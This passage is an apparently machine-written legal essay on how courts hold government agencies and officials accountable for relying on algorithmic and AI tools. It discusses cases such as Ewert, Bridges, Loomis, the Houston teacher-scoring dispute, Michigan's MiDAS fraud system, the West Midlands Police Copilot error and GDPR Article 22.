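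For the constitutional claims, Judge McMahon did not have to decide which official was most at fault, because DOGE and the NEH are both part of the government. But the *ultra vires* claim required her to establish who had really made the decision. She called Fox and Cavanaugh the "de facto ultimate decisionmakers", described McDonald as "powerless" and called his signature "a fig leaf". These findings carried no direct penalty. Whether officials can be made to pay personally depends on separate immunity rules.

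The law can treat the same act as the government's for one purpose but not for another. Governments are generally immune from being sued without their consent, but courts allow suits against officials who exceed their powers, on the theory that such conduct is not the state's. Yet the same conduct counts as the state's when the question is whether it violated constitutional rights. A finding that the government acted is therefore a legal conclusion for a particular purpose, and it does not identify the person who should have acted differently.

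McDonald's responsibility is the hardest to judge. The notices carried his name and email address, so he could easily have become a moral crumple zone for DOGE's choices. The judge's findings protect him from that, but calling him "powerless" seems too generous. He knew some of the reasons were bad and objected, yet he still let DOGE use his name. Refusing might not have saved any grants, since Fox had implied DOGE would go ahead without him. But it would have forced DOGE to act openly in its own name, and grantees would have had an immediate reason to ask what authority it had. According to ACLS, the administration has since nominated McDonald to be the agency's permanent chair.

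### The appeal

The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket showed no decision by late August, and there appears to have been none by early December. On 5 August the trial judge ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees. The plaintiffs had asked for 15%, but she noted that any money held back could not go to the work the NEH had approved.

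The government may well focus on whether the case was in the right court. It led with that argument in October in its appeal over Harvard's cancelled funding, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). In August another appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out, according to Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026). That objection is weaker against the NEH order because the order does not require payment.

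If the Second Circuit decides that the claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, it could overturn the judgment without considering ChatGPT. It could also uphold the judgment solely because DOGE lacked authority, which would leave the attribution question unreviewed. Other courts may find the district court's reasoning persuasive, but its opinion does not bind them.

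## The duty to check a tool before relying on it

The NEH ruling did not decide whether an agency breaks the law simply by acting on the output of a tool it has never tested. Other courts have considered what an agency must know before it relies on a tool. Under their rulings, an agency may have to test the tool on the kinds of people or projects it will be used to judge, check the result in the particular case, and give the person affected reasons specific enough to dispute.

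An agency can fulfil one of these duties and neglect the others. A benefits tool that was 98% accurate in tests still gives the wrong result for one claimant in 50, so a reviewer has to look at the individual file. But correcting one file does not fix the tool, and a claimant whose letter gives only "undeclared earnings" as the reason cannot point out an error the reviewer missed.

### Testing the tool

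The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected that the tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Staff had considered his scores when they set his security level, refused him escorted leave and decided whether to recommend parole. An expert witness thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, but could not say whether the difference was trivial or serious.

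The prison service had known of this concern since 2000 and had done no research on these tools. A statute required it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible, and seven of the nine judges held that it had breached this duty. Ewert did not have to prove his scores were wrong, because the issue was whether the service had made a reasonable effort to find out. The government argued that the tools were valuable because they were more objective than a clinician's impression. Justice Wagner answered that this was all the more reason to make sure they were accurate.

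The remedy was modest: the court declared that the service had broken the law, and said the service must at least research the tools' validity for Indigenous prisoners if it wanted to keep using them. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because he had no proof that the tools overestimated the risk Indigenous prisoners posed. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping, such as copying a test score correctly into a file. An agency whose statute has no accuracy clause might win a similar case.

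In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the English Court of Appeal reached a similar result under equality law. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition to compare people in Cardiff crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who said the cameras had scanned him twice, complained that the force had never found out whether the software misidentified women and ethnic minorities more often. Public bodies in Britain must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court held that this duty includes taking reasonable steps to get missing information, and that an authority cannot delegate it.

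A police officer reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no racial bias. He classed the people in about 205 of the false alerts as white northern Europeans. The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert. His numbers are therefore consistent with bias in either direction. Suppose 100,000 people passed the cameras. If 1,000 of them belonged to other groups, the software wrongly flagged 0.3% of those people and 0.2% of the white northern Europeans. If 10,000 belonged to other groups, it wrongly flagged 0.03% of them and 0.23% of the white northern Europeans.

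The force also argued that two people had to agree with a match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people misidentify faces too, and that this check did not show whether the software was biased. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The judges called that understandable but held that it did not excuse the force from its own duty.

Nobody had proved that the software was biased. The equality duty governs how an authority makes a decision rather than the outcome, so a police force that tested its software properly could keep using it. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested a later version and found no statistically significant racial difference at a strict match setting, but more false matches for Black people at looser settings. An officer checking alerts one at a time would probably not have discovered this difference.

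Where no such statute applies, the duty is weaker. English law requires any public decision-maker to take reasonable steps to inform itself, a principle from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside. But a court will usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough.

### Hard look review in the United States

In the NEH case, Judge McMahon left undecided the claim that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious". That claim is the main way to challenge a US agency's reasoning, and lawyers call the courts' approach to it "hard look" review. The leading case, *State Farm* (1983), arose when the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency reasoned that carmakers would fit automatic belts that people could detach, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that this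 was arbitrary and that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice.

Courts have applied this test to computer models for decades. In a 1983 case about leaded petrol, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods, and defend them fully if somebody challenges them. In 1994 the same court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a standard model of how gases spread through the air. The agency had applied it to an industrial chemical that is not normally a gas, without adequately explaining why the model still fitted.

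A court also judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If nobody tested a tool before the decision, government lawyers cannot justify the decision with a test they commission for the trial.

An agency that relied on a risk score would therefore need a record of what the score predicts, how often it is wrong in similar cases, and why any known weakness did not matter. The agency cannot list a language model's assumptions as it could those of an air-pollution model. It can test the language model on old files for which staff have already established the right answer, but it is unsettled whether a court would accept that as a full defence. Ascher argues that a language model may be unsuitable for a task if officials have no practical way to tell whether its output is accurate and reliable.

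Hard look review has large gaps. Judges tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions. Haim adds that much of what agencies do, such as setting enforcement priorities, largely escapes review, so an agency may never have to defend a model it uses to choose whom to investigate. He also observes that agencies' internal quality programmes have often improved accuracy more than lawsuits have.

### Checking the individual result

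The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) permitted judges to use a secret risk score in sentencing, within limits. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten, classed him as high risk on all three scales. The trial judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

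Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The court disagreed, because his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record and he could have corrected any errors in them. It held that judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

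These safeguards are weaker than they look. Loomis could have spotted an arrest that the report counted twice, but not a mistake in how the program weighed arrests. A judge also learns from the warnings that a score may be unreliable, but not how unreliable or in which direction. One warning was that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population. In *Ewert*, a similar lack of evidence meant the prison service had to do the research.

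The rule that a score must not decide the outcome is also easy to satisfy. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had given it "little or no weight". Loomis had no way to disprove this, and if it was true, the judge had not needed the score. A benefits agency could put a similar assurance in every refusal letter. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

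Checking an individual result from a language model can be as simple as looking up a citation. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment of KMG Wires, an Indian company, because the tax officer had cited three court decisions that did not exist. The officer had assessed the company's income at about 279 million rupees, nine times what it had declared, and had overlooked a supplier's reply confirming some disputed purchases. The judges warned officials with quasi-judicial powers not to rely blindly on AI results, and sent the case back for a new assessment. The error would have been harder to catch if the AI had misdescribed a real decision, because the officer would have had to read the decision to find it.

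A British tax judge, Christopher McNall, took more care in a 2025 dispute over the disclosure of documents, *VP Evans v HMRC*. He stated in his decision that he had used AI to summarise the papers, had checked the summaries for accuracy and had not used AI for legal research. Such a statement helps the losing party, who can compare the summary with the documents. It would be much less useful from an official who signs 500 letters a day and has little time to check each one.

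### Reasons a person can contest

Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software it did not understand. The software, made by SAS, compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district counted teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. A teacher at −2.01 could therefore lose her job while one at −1.99 was in a safer category, although the difference between their scores was not statistically meaningful.

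*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how little anyone could check the teachers' scores. SAS kept its code secret, and the district did not audit the scores. Even if someone found a mistake in one teacher's score, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay to reanalyze every teacher, which might change all the other scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did but still could not reproduce the scores.

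The judge held that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and so could lose their jobs by mistake without due process. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

This pretrial ruling let one claim go ahead, and it depended on the teachers' legally protected interest in their jobs. The judge dismissed the claim that the scores were an irrational way to measure teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Teachers were therefore entitled to a way of checking the calculation, but not to a good measure of their work. Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the settlement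 in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, demanded more openness in two 2019 cases, also brought by teachers. The education ministry had used a program to assign newly hired teachers to posts, and some had to move far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. The ministry could not explain why. In *Sentenza n. 2270* (Consiglio di Stato, 2019), the court treated the program's rule as an administrative act in its own right. As Desantis (2019) discusses in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, this means that people must be able to know what the rule is. They are entitled to learn who wrote it, what data it uses and how it ranks priorities, in language that a citizen or a judge can understand.

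The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 8472/2019* (2019) applied this reasoning to a program for transferring teachers between schools. It rejected commercial confidentiality as an excuse, on the ground that a company that supplies software used to exercise public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. Both programs followed coded rules, which the ministry could in principle have written out in Italian. An agency that used a neural network would have to meet the standard another way or give up the tool.

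Canadian courts have paid more attention to the reasons the software helps produce than to the software itself. The immigration department uses a spreadsheet program called Chinook to show officers many visa applications at once and to help them write refusal notes from standard wording. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. In a 2021 affidavit, the department explained that it does not keep the officers' working spreadsheets, so only the final notes survive.

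In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that software had decided his case. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, with some input assembled by software. It added that the test was still whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of the use of AI. That test comes from *Vavilov* (2019), in which Canada's Supreme Court required decisions to be justified, transparent and intelligible. An applicant can therefore win if the notes on her case ignore her evidence, whether an officer or a template produced them.

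The approach is practical because judges do not have to investigate how the software works. But it makes the written reasons the main evidence of how the officer decided, even though they may be standard phrases the officer selected in a few seconds. Courts also accept short reasons from visa officers because the officers handle so many applications.

### Secret tools and human experts

Officials have always relied on experts, such as doctors and surveyors, whose work they could not do themselves. In practice, a chance to repeat an expert's test can be more useful than the right to ask her how she reached her conclusion, although that right is the usual argument for treating software differently. In a 1982 case that the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas later relied on, two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found cocaine in their urine. They had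 been able to cross-examine the laboratory's director, but the appeals court held that the dismissals were unfair because the samples no longer existed and could not be tested again.

American law sometimes tolerates secrecy from human experts too. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker had claimed disability benefits, and an expert testified that about 360,000 jobs nationwide were still suitable for him. She based this partly on her own surveys, which she would not hand over because they contained confidential client information. The Supreme Court held six to three that an agency may rely on such testimony. Refusing to share the data can make an expert less believable, but it does not automatically disqualify her evidence.

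A software supplier could cite *Biestek* to defend its secrecy, but in that case the claimant's lawyer could still ask the expert where her numbers came from, and the presiding official could judge whether she was being evasive. Her mistakes also affected only the hearings at which she testified, while a faulty model can affect every case an agency decides.

Human judgment is also opaque, as defenders of opaque tools argue, but that does not excuse an agency from testing a tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *Loomis* that officials have often decided how to treat and supervise offenders by intuition or habit, and a caseworker's stated reasons may be rationalisations. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who would ban a tool merely because nobody can fully explain it. However, one of the main advantages of software over a caseworker is that staff can run it on 10,000 old files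 and count the errors, and an agency gives up that advantage if it never runs such a test.

Trade secrecy is easier to avoid than technical opacity, because the supplier knows how the tool was built and has chosen not to disclose it. An agency can refuse to buy from such a supplier or require independent testing in the contract. The facial recognition tests show that a laboratory can measure a system's errors without publishing its code.

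Whether secrecy should rule out a tool depends on how the agency uses the output. A tax authority has a good reason to hide how it selects returns for audit, since people who knew the criteria could evade them. If the auditor finds undeclared income in a taxpayer's bank records, the taxpayer can dispute those records without seeing the score. In Houston, the score itself was the ground for dismissal, and a teacher who could not examine it had nothing else to dispute. An agency should not be able to refuse or dismiss anyone because of a score that the person cannot examine. The tax authority should still have to test its selection model, because honest taxpayers whom it wrongly selects still have to go through an audit.

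## Whether reliance on a tool protects the official personally

An agency that relies on an untested tool may lose in court, but the official who used it seldom has to pay anything. Honest reliance on a tool usually defeats a claim for damages against the official. It is a weaker defense to a disciplinary charge of carelessness, and an official who owes no damages may still be disciplined or lose her job. The state may have to compensate the citizen even if no official owes damages, and the official's honest reliance should not affect whether it does.

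### Suing an official

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue American state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. It does not allow suits against a state, and a supervisor is not liable merely because a subordinate broke the law. Officials also have qualified immunity, which courts often say protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". To overcome it, the person suing must show that the official violated a constitutional right and that the right was "clearly established" at the time. Earlier rulings must have put the answer beyond debate, though they need not match the facts exactly.

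An official who follows a tool will usually be immune. If software misreads a payslip and a caseworker refuses the claim, she has made a factual mistake, and the Constitution guarantees a fair procedure but not a correct answer. If the complaint is that she should not have trusted the software, there may be no similar earlier case. However, the test is what a reasonable official would have known, so her sincerity will not protect her if the law was clear.

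England, Australia and Canada have a tort called misfeasance in public office, which depends on the official's actual state of mind. The House of Lords defined it in 2000, when depositors of the collapsed bank BCCI sued the Bank of England. The official must have meant to harm someone, or have known that she was acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm. Recklessness is enough only if she was aware of the risk and ignored it. In a 1995 Australian case, stock inspectors stopped a family from moving its cattle during a disease campaign, though they had no legal power to do so. The High Court held that this was not misfeasance, because the inspectors honestly believed they had the power.

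An official who trusts a tool is in much the same position, even if her trust is foolish. She would risk liability if she read an audit showing that a fifth of the tool's refusals were wrong and kept signing its refusals. The tort therefore gives officials a reason not to read such audits. A court can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as recklessness, but such avoidance is hard to prove.

Even officials who lose lawsuits rarely pay the damages themselves. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor, found in a 2014 study of police departments that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases.

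### How Michigan's computer found fraud

After the 2008 financial crisis, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency responded by hiring private firms to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). MiDAS cost $52 million, and the state later admitted that nobody had double-checked its conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The system made fraud findings automatically from October 2013 to August 2015.

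The fullest description of how MiDAS worked is in a 2023 dissenting opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. An investigation began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between benefits and earnings. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged people's income. It spread a quarter's earnings evenly over 13 weeks, so wages from a job that began in March could make benefits paid in January look improper.

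MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". One question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the program ignored the answer "no". The result depended on a second question, about why the person believed they were entitled to benefits, and the answer choices did not include having met the conditions.

| Reply to the second question | What MiDAS concluded |
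|---|---|
| Had not been paid when reporting, reported net pay, did not understand the rules, or thought the employer reported earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or certified the claim | Fraud |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |
| "Other" | No automatic finding |

Most of the fraud findings resulted from people not replying to a notice, according to the US Department of Labor. MiDAS searched six years of past claims and sent notices to whatever address was on file, or posted them to online accounts that people might not have opened for years. The penalty was four times the benefit, with interest of 1% a month. A $400 payment that MiDAS classified as fraudulent four years later became a debt of $3,232. State auditors found that staff left more than 90% of calls to the number on the letter unanswered. The agency collected unpaid debts by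 taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

A review published in December 2016 found that 93% of about 22,000 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). The dissenting judge noted that people had since questioned this figure. A larger review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator. The cases that reached investigators may have been different from the others, so the gap does not measure how much the investigators helped.

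In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much worse at judging intent, which determined the penalty, than at finding overpayments.

### The claims against officials and contractors

In March 2017 a group of claimants sued nineteen agency staff and three contractors under Section 1983 and other laws. No caseworker had decided their cases, so there was no obvious individual to sue. The claimants argued that the people who set up and ran MiDAS had deprived them of a fair procedure.

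The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let that claim proceed and refused the officials immunity. As Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) explains, the claimants alleged that the agency had ended their benefits and seized their tax refunds without a meaningful hearing beforehand, and the right to such a hearing was already clearly established. The judges observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" and thought it made no difference that a computer had carried out the process.

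At that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true. By 2023 the case had shrunk to four plaintiffs, because the trial judge had refused to let it proceed as a class action. He had also dismissed the claims against all the agency staff except Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy group. The evidence showed these four plaintiffs had stopped claiming benefits before MiDAS accused them. The agency had sent them notices and given them 30 days to object, and it took money from them only months or years later.

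Two of the three appeal judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that this procedure was inadequate, so Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. They did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional. They thought MiDAS should never have had the power to judge a claimant's intent, but said they would have ruled the same way if staff had done everything by hand: "Technology has nothing to do with it". Relying on a tool therefore neither helped nor hurt the two supervisors. The plaintiffs also could not use the unanswered telephones against them, because nobody had produced evidence connecting either supervisor with that failure.

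Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She thought the harm occurred as soon as the agency declared the plaintiffs guilty, and the only step before that was a questionnaire that did not tell them what they were accused of. She would have let a jury decide what the two supervisors knew. Geskey had repeatedly advised against letting the program infer fraud from people's answers, and Moffett-Massey had refused to change it. Geskey then drafted a letter defending the practice to the Department of Labor for her to sign. An official who has received such a warning is doing more than trusting a tool, but the warning made no difference under the majority's reasoning, which depended on the state of the law.

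The software company SAS left the case early. Its law firm, BSP (2020), says the judge found that neither SAS nor its software had any part in the plaintiffs' injuries. The other two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, largely failed to end the case without a trial, and in 2022 the judge refused to reconsider (*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). The claims against them were still pending in June 2023.

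### The state pays

Other claimants sued the agency itself in state court, under Michigan's constitution. The agency had demanded $19,910 from one of them, Grant Bauserman, in December 2014. He objected in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. He and the others still wanted compensation for how the agency had treated them.

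In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges held that the state owes damages when it violates a person's constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The state is also responsible for what its agents do, whether or not they were following official policy. The claimants therefore did not have to prove which official was at fault, which had been the main difficulty in the federal case. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept the test that Michigan's lower courts had been using and refused damages under it.

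The state agreed to settle for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge approved the agreement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims in Bauserman v. State* (2024). The legislature had already voted to set aside public money for it, as MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reported. MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Carr counts about 3,000 people in the settlement, so the average share was less than $7,000 even before lawyers' fees. The settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a cut-off date, Michigan Public (2022) reported.

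Taxpayers also funded $20.8 million in refunds after the 2017 review. Moffett-Massey's superior reassigned her from the director's job in January 2017, but the 2023 ruling meant neither she nor Geskey owed the plaintiffs anything.

### The football match that never happened

Senior officials at West Midlands Police faced consequences much faster, although no court has found anyone liable. In October 2025 the force recommended that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. It made this recommendation to Birmingham's safety advisory group, a committee that considers the risks of public events. The force's written report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had made up.

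Craig Guildford, the chief constable, gave Parliament's Home Affairs Committee two wrong explanations. In December he attributed the mistake to a search of social media. In early January he said that the force did not use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google. On 12 January he wrote to correct this and apologise, saying he had only just learned that the source was Copilot.

Two days later Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, gave his preliminary findings. Jacques (2026), in *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reports that Cooke found the force too ready to interpret new information as support for what it already believed. Cooke also found that it had exaggerated the behaviour of Maccabi fans in Amsterdam in 2024 and had been slow to consult local Jewish representatives. An invented match is easier to miss in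 a report whose writers already expect trouble.

The invention may not have changed the outcome. Cooke found that the advisory group had based its decision on oral briefings on 7 and 16 October, which were accurate apart from one discrepancy. But the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, says the ban was based on a written briefing of 24 October.

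The home secretary told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford, but only the local police and crime commissioner could dismiss him. He retired on 16 January. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure Over Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that he received £57,800 on leaving.

On 26 August the IOPC (2026) announced that it had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. Three of them may have committed gross misconduct, the category that can lead to dismissal:

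- A staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.
- A senior officer who led the work on the written briefing allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate.
- Guildford allegedly failed to scrutinise such an influential document properly.

The other two are senior officers under investigation for less serious misconduct, over how they supervised the planning or the briefing and their alleged lack of balance towards Maccabi fans. Receiving a notice does not mean an officer has been found to have committed misconduct, and the IOPC appears to have announced no outcome by early December. Guildford's retirement does not protect him completely, because a misconduct panel can decide that a former officer would have been dismissed if he were still serving, and bar him from policing.

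The allegations about the false information do not require that anyone knew the match was fictitious, because carelessness can be enough for discipline. A supporter who sued one of these officers for misfeasance would have to prove much more, and the force says the inspectorate recognised that the force's errors were unintentional. The IOPC's investigation covers everyone from the researcher to the chief constable, which reduces the risk that the most junior person becomes a moral crumple zone. It is still unclear who typed the question into Copilot, because in Jacques's account of the inspectorate's findings, Guildford compiled the AI material himself.

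### When a lawyer's or superior's approval counts

Long before AI, officials defended themselves by saying that someone qualified had approved their actions. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), a Los Angeles detective was looking for a man who had fired a sawn-off shotgun at his girlfriend. The detective drafted a warrant to search the home of the man's former foster mother for any guns and gang-related items. His superiors and a prosecutor approved the draft before a judge issued the warrant. The foster mother sued, arguing that the warrant was too broad.

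The US Supreme Court held that the officers were immune. The majority treated the approvals as relevant, but not conclusive, to whether a reasonable officer could have thought the warrant was valid. Justice Sotomayor objected that this would excuse an incompetent officer whenever his superiors were incompetent too.

Lower courts have examined lawyers' advice more closely, notably in a 1990 case about a search without a warrant by Wyoming's environmental agency. Their rulings and the older criminal cases on advice of counsel suggest that reliance on advice counts as good faith under these conditions:

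- **Timing.** The official asked before acting, and acted before the circumstances changed.
- **Disclosure.** She gave the adviser all the relevant facts, including the unhelpful ones.
- **Competence.** The adviser knew that area of law and had the job of giving such advice.
- **Specificity.** The advice was unequivocal and concerned this particular act.
- **Honesty.** She wanted to know the answer, believed it and stayed within it.
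- **Plausibility.** The act was not so plainly unlawful that a reasonable official would have realised the advice was wrong.

### Asking until the model says yes

Suppose a city's rules allow a licensing manager to suspend a food stall's permit before a hearing only if the stall is an "imminent danger" to health. An inspector found a broken refrigerator, and the owner has since replaced it. The manager asks a language model whether he can suspend the permit immediately. The answer is no, because the danger has passed. He asks again without mentioning the new refrigerator, and the answer is that it depends on how warm the food became. On his fifth attempt, he asks whether he can suspend a permit immediately if a stall is an imminent danger to health, and the answer is yes. He suspends the permit that afternoon and puts only the last answer in the file.

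That answer is correct but does not help him, because he assumed what he needed advice about. He meets the condition on timing but fails those on disclosure and specificity, since his final question left out everything about this stall. Whether he meets the competence condition depends on evidence he may not have. A current model may be more accurate about the rules than a small city's part-time lawyer, but somebody would have to test it on similar questions to find out. Honesty is his biggest problem, because he had already received the model's explanation of why his plan was unlawful. If the stall owner sued for misfeasance in a country that has that tort, those earlier answers would be her best evidence that he knew.

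Now suppose he gives all the facts every time and changes only the wording. Assume the model is right 90% of the time, whether or not the act is lawful, that each attempt is independent, and that the act is as likely to be lawful as not. If he asks once and gets a yes, there is a 90% chance that the act is lawful. If he asks up to ten times, he will get at least one yes for about 65% of unlawful acts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and for nearly all lawful ones. Someone who sees only that yes, and knows he might have asked up to ten times, should put the chance that the act is lawful at about 61%. In practice a model's answers to similar questions are not independent, so the figures would differ.

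Officials can also ask different human advisers until one gives the answer they want. US government lawyers wrote opinions in 2002 approving brutal interrogation methods, and Congress later made good-faith reliance on counsel "an important factor" in interrogators' defence. But a lawyer remembers earlier questions and risks her licence if she gives dishonest advice. An official using an AI tool can start a new chat in seconds, and it may have no record of the earlier ones.

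### Whether such an opinion should be a defence

Supporters of a defence can point out that many small agencies have no lawyer readily available. An official who checks with a good model is more careful than one who acts on a hunch, and punishing both equally would discourage checking. Lawyers also make mistakes, so if a tested model is as accurate as the agency's lawyer, protecting only officials who consulted the lawyer seems arbitrary. A stored conversation with a model can also be better evidence than two people's memories of a telephone call. Where the state compensates victims, as Michigan eventually did for some, protecting the official need not leave them without a remedy.

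The last argument fails where the state cannot be sued or the victim has missed the deadline, as happened to many people MiDAS accused. There is also nobody to hold responsible for a bad AI opinion in the way that a professional body can discipline a lawyer. If thousands of officials use the same model, they may all repeat its mistake and claim the defence. Suppliers might also compete to sell models that approve more of what customers want to do.

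A separate defence also seems unnecessary. Under qualified immunity, an official usually does not need the opinion if the law was unclear, and it will seldom protect him if the law was clear. In a misfeasance claim, an honest belief that the act was lawful is already a defence, and the opinion is evidence of that belief. A new defence would mainly help officials whose belief was unreasonable or dishonest.

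Courts and disciplinary panels should therefore count an AI opinion as evidence of good faith only if the official produces the whole exchange. The licensing manager, for example, would have to hand over all five questions. American courts already apply a similar rule to lawyers' advice. A defendant who uses that advice as a defense generally has to give up its confidentiality, even for the parts that hurt his case.

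## When human involvement counts as meaningful in law

A benefits caseworker has four minutes for each file. An AI system has scored how likely the claimant is to have broken income-reporting rules, and it recommends continuing or stopping the payment. The caseworker may reject the recommendation if she enters a written reason. If she wrongly stops a payment because she trusted the system, she probably won't be liable for damages, because she acted honestly. But the agency may still have broken European data protection law, under which a decision can be unlawful if no person contributed enough to it.

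An official's workload can limit her power to override an AI system's recommendations. Suppose she must finish 100 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. At four minutes each, they take 400 minutes, which leaves 50. If each override requires a written reason that takes ten minutes, she can override five recommendations a day. If the system is wrong about ten files, she has time to correct only half of them, even if she notices every mistake. Yet the agency could truthfully tell a court that she was free to override any recommendation.

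### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefits clearly has such an effect, so disputes are usually about the word "solely".

An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need the legal authorisation. A benefits claimant, for example, has no contract with the benefits office, and her consent is hardly free if she needs the money.

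Scholars used to disagree about whether Article 22 banned decisions made solely by software or only let people object to them. Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the EU's Court of Justice settled the question in 2023, ruling that the article is a ban with exceptions. A ban also protects people who do not know that software decided their case and so would not think to object.

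A person subject to an automated decision also has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that trade secrecy does not justify a blanket refusal to explain. A court or regulator has to weigh the secret against the person's rights. Mike reports that national courts disagree about whether this right to an explanation extends to decisions outside Article 22. An agency that can point to a human reviewer may therefore avoid the ban and, in some countries, the duty to explain.

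Regulators recognized that an agency could add a reviewer just to meet the legal test for human involvement. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities jointly advised that a "token gesture" was not enough and that the reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) added in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not routinely apply it.

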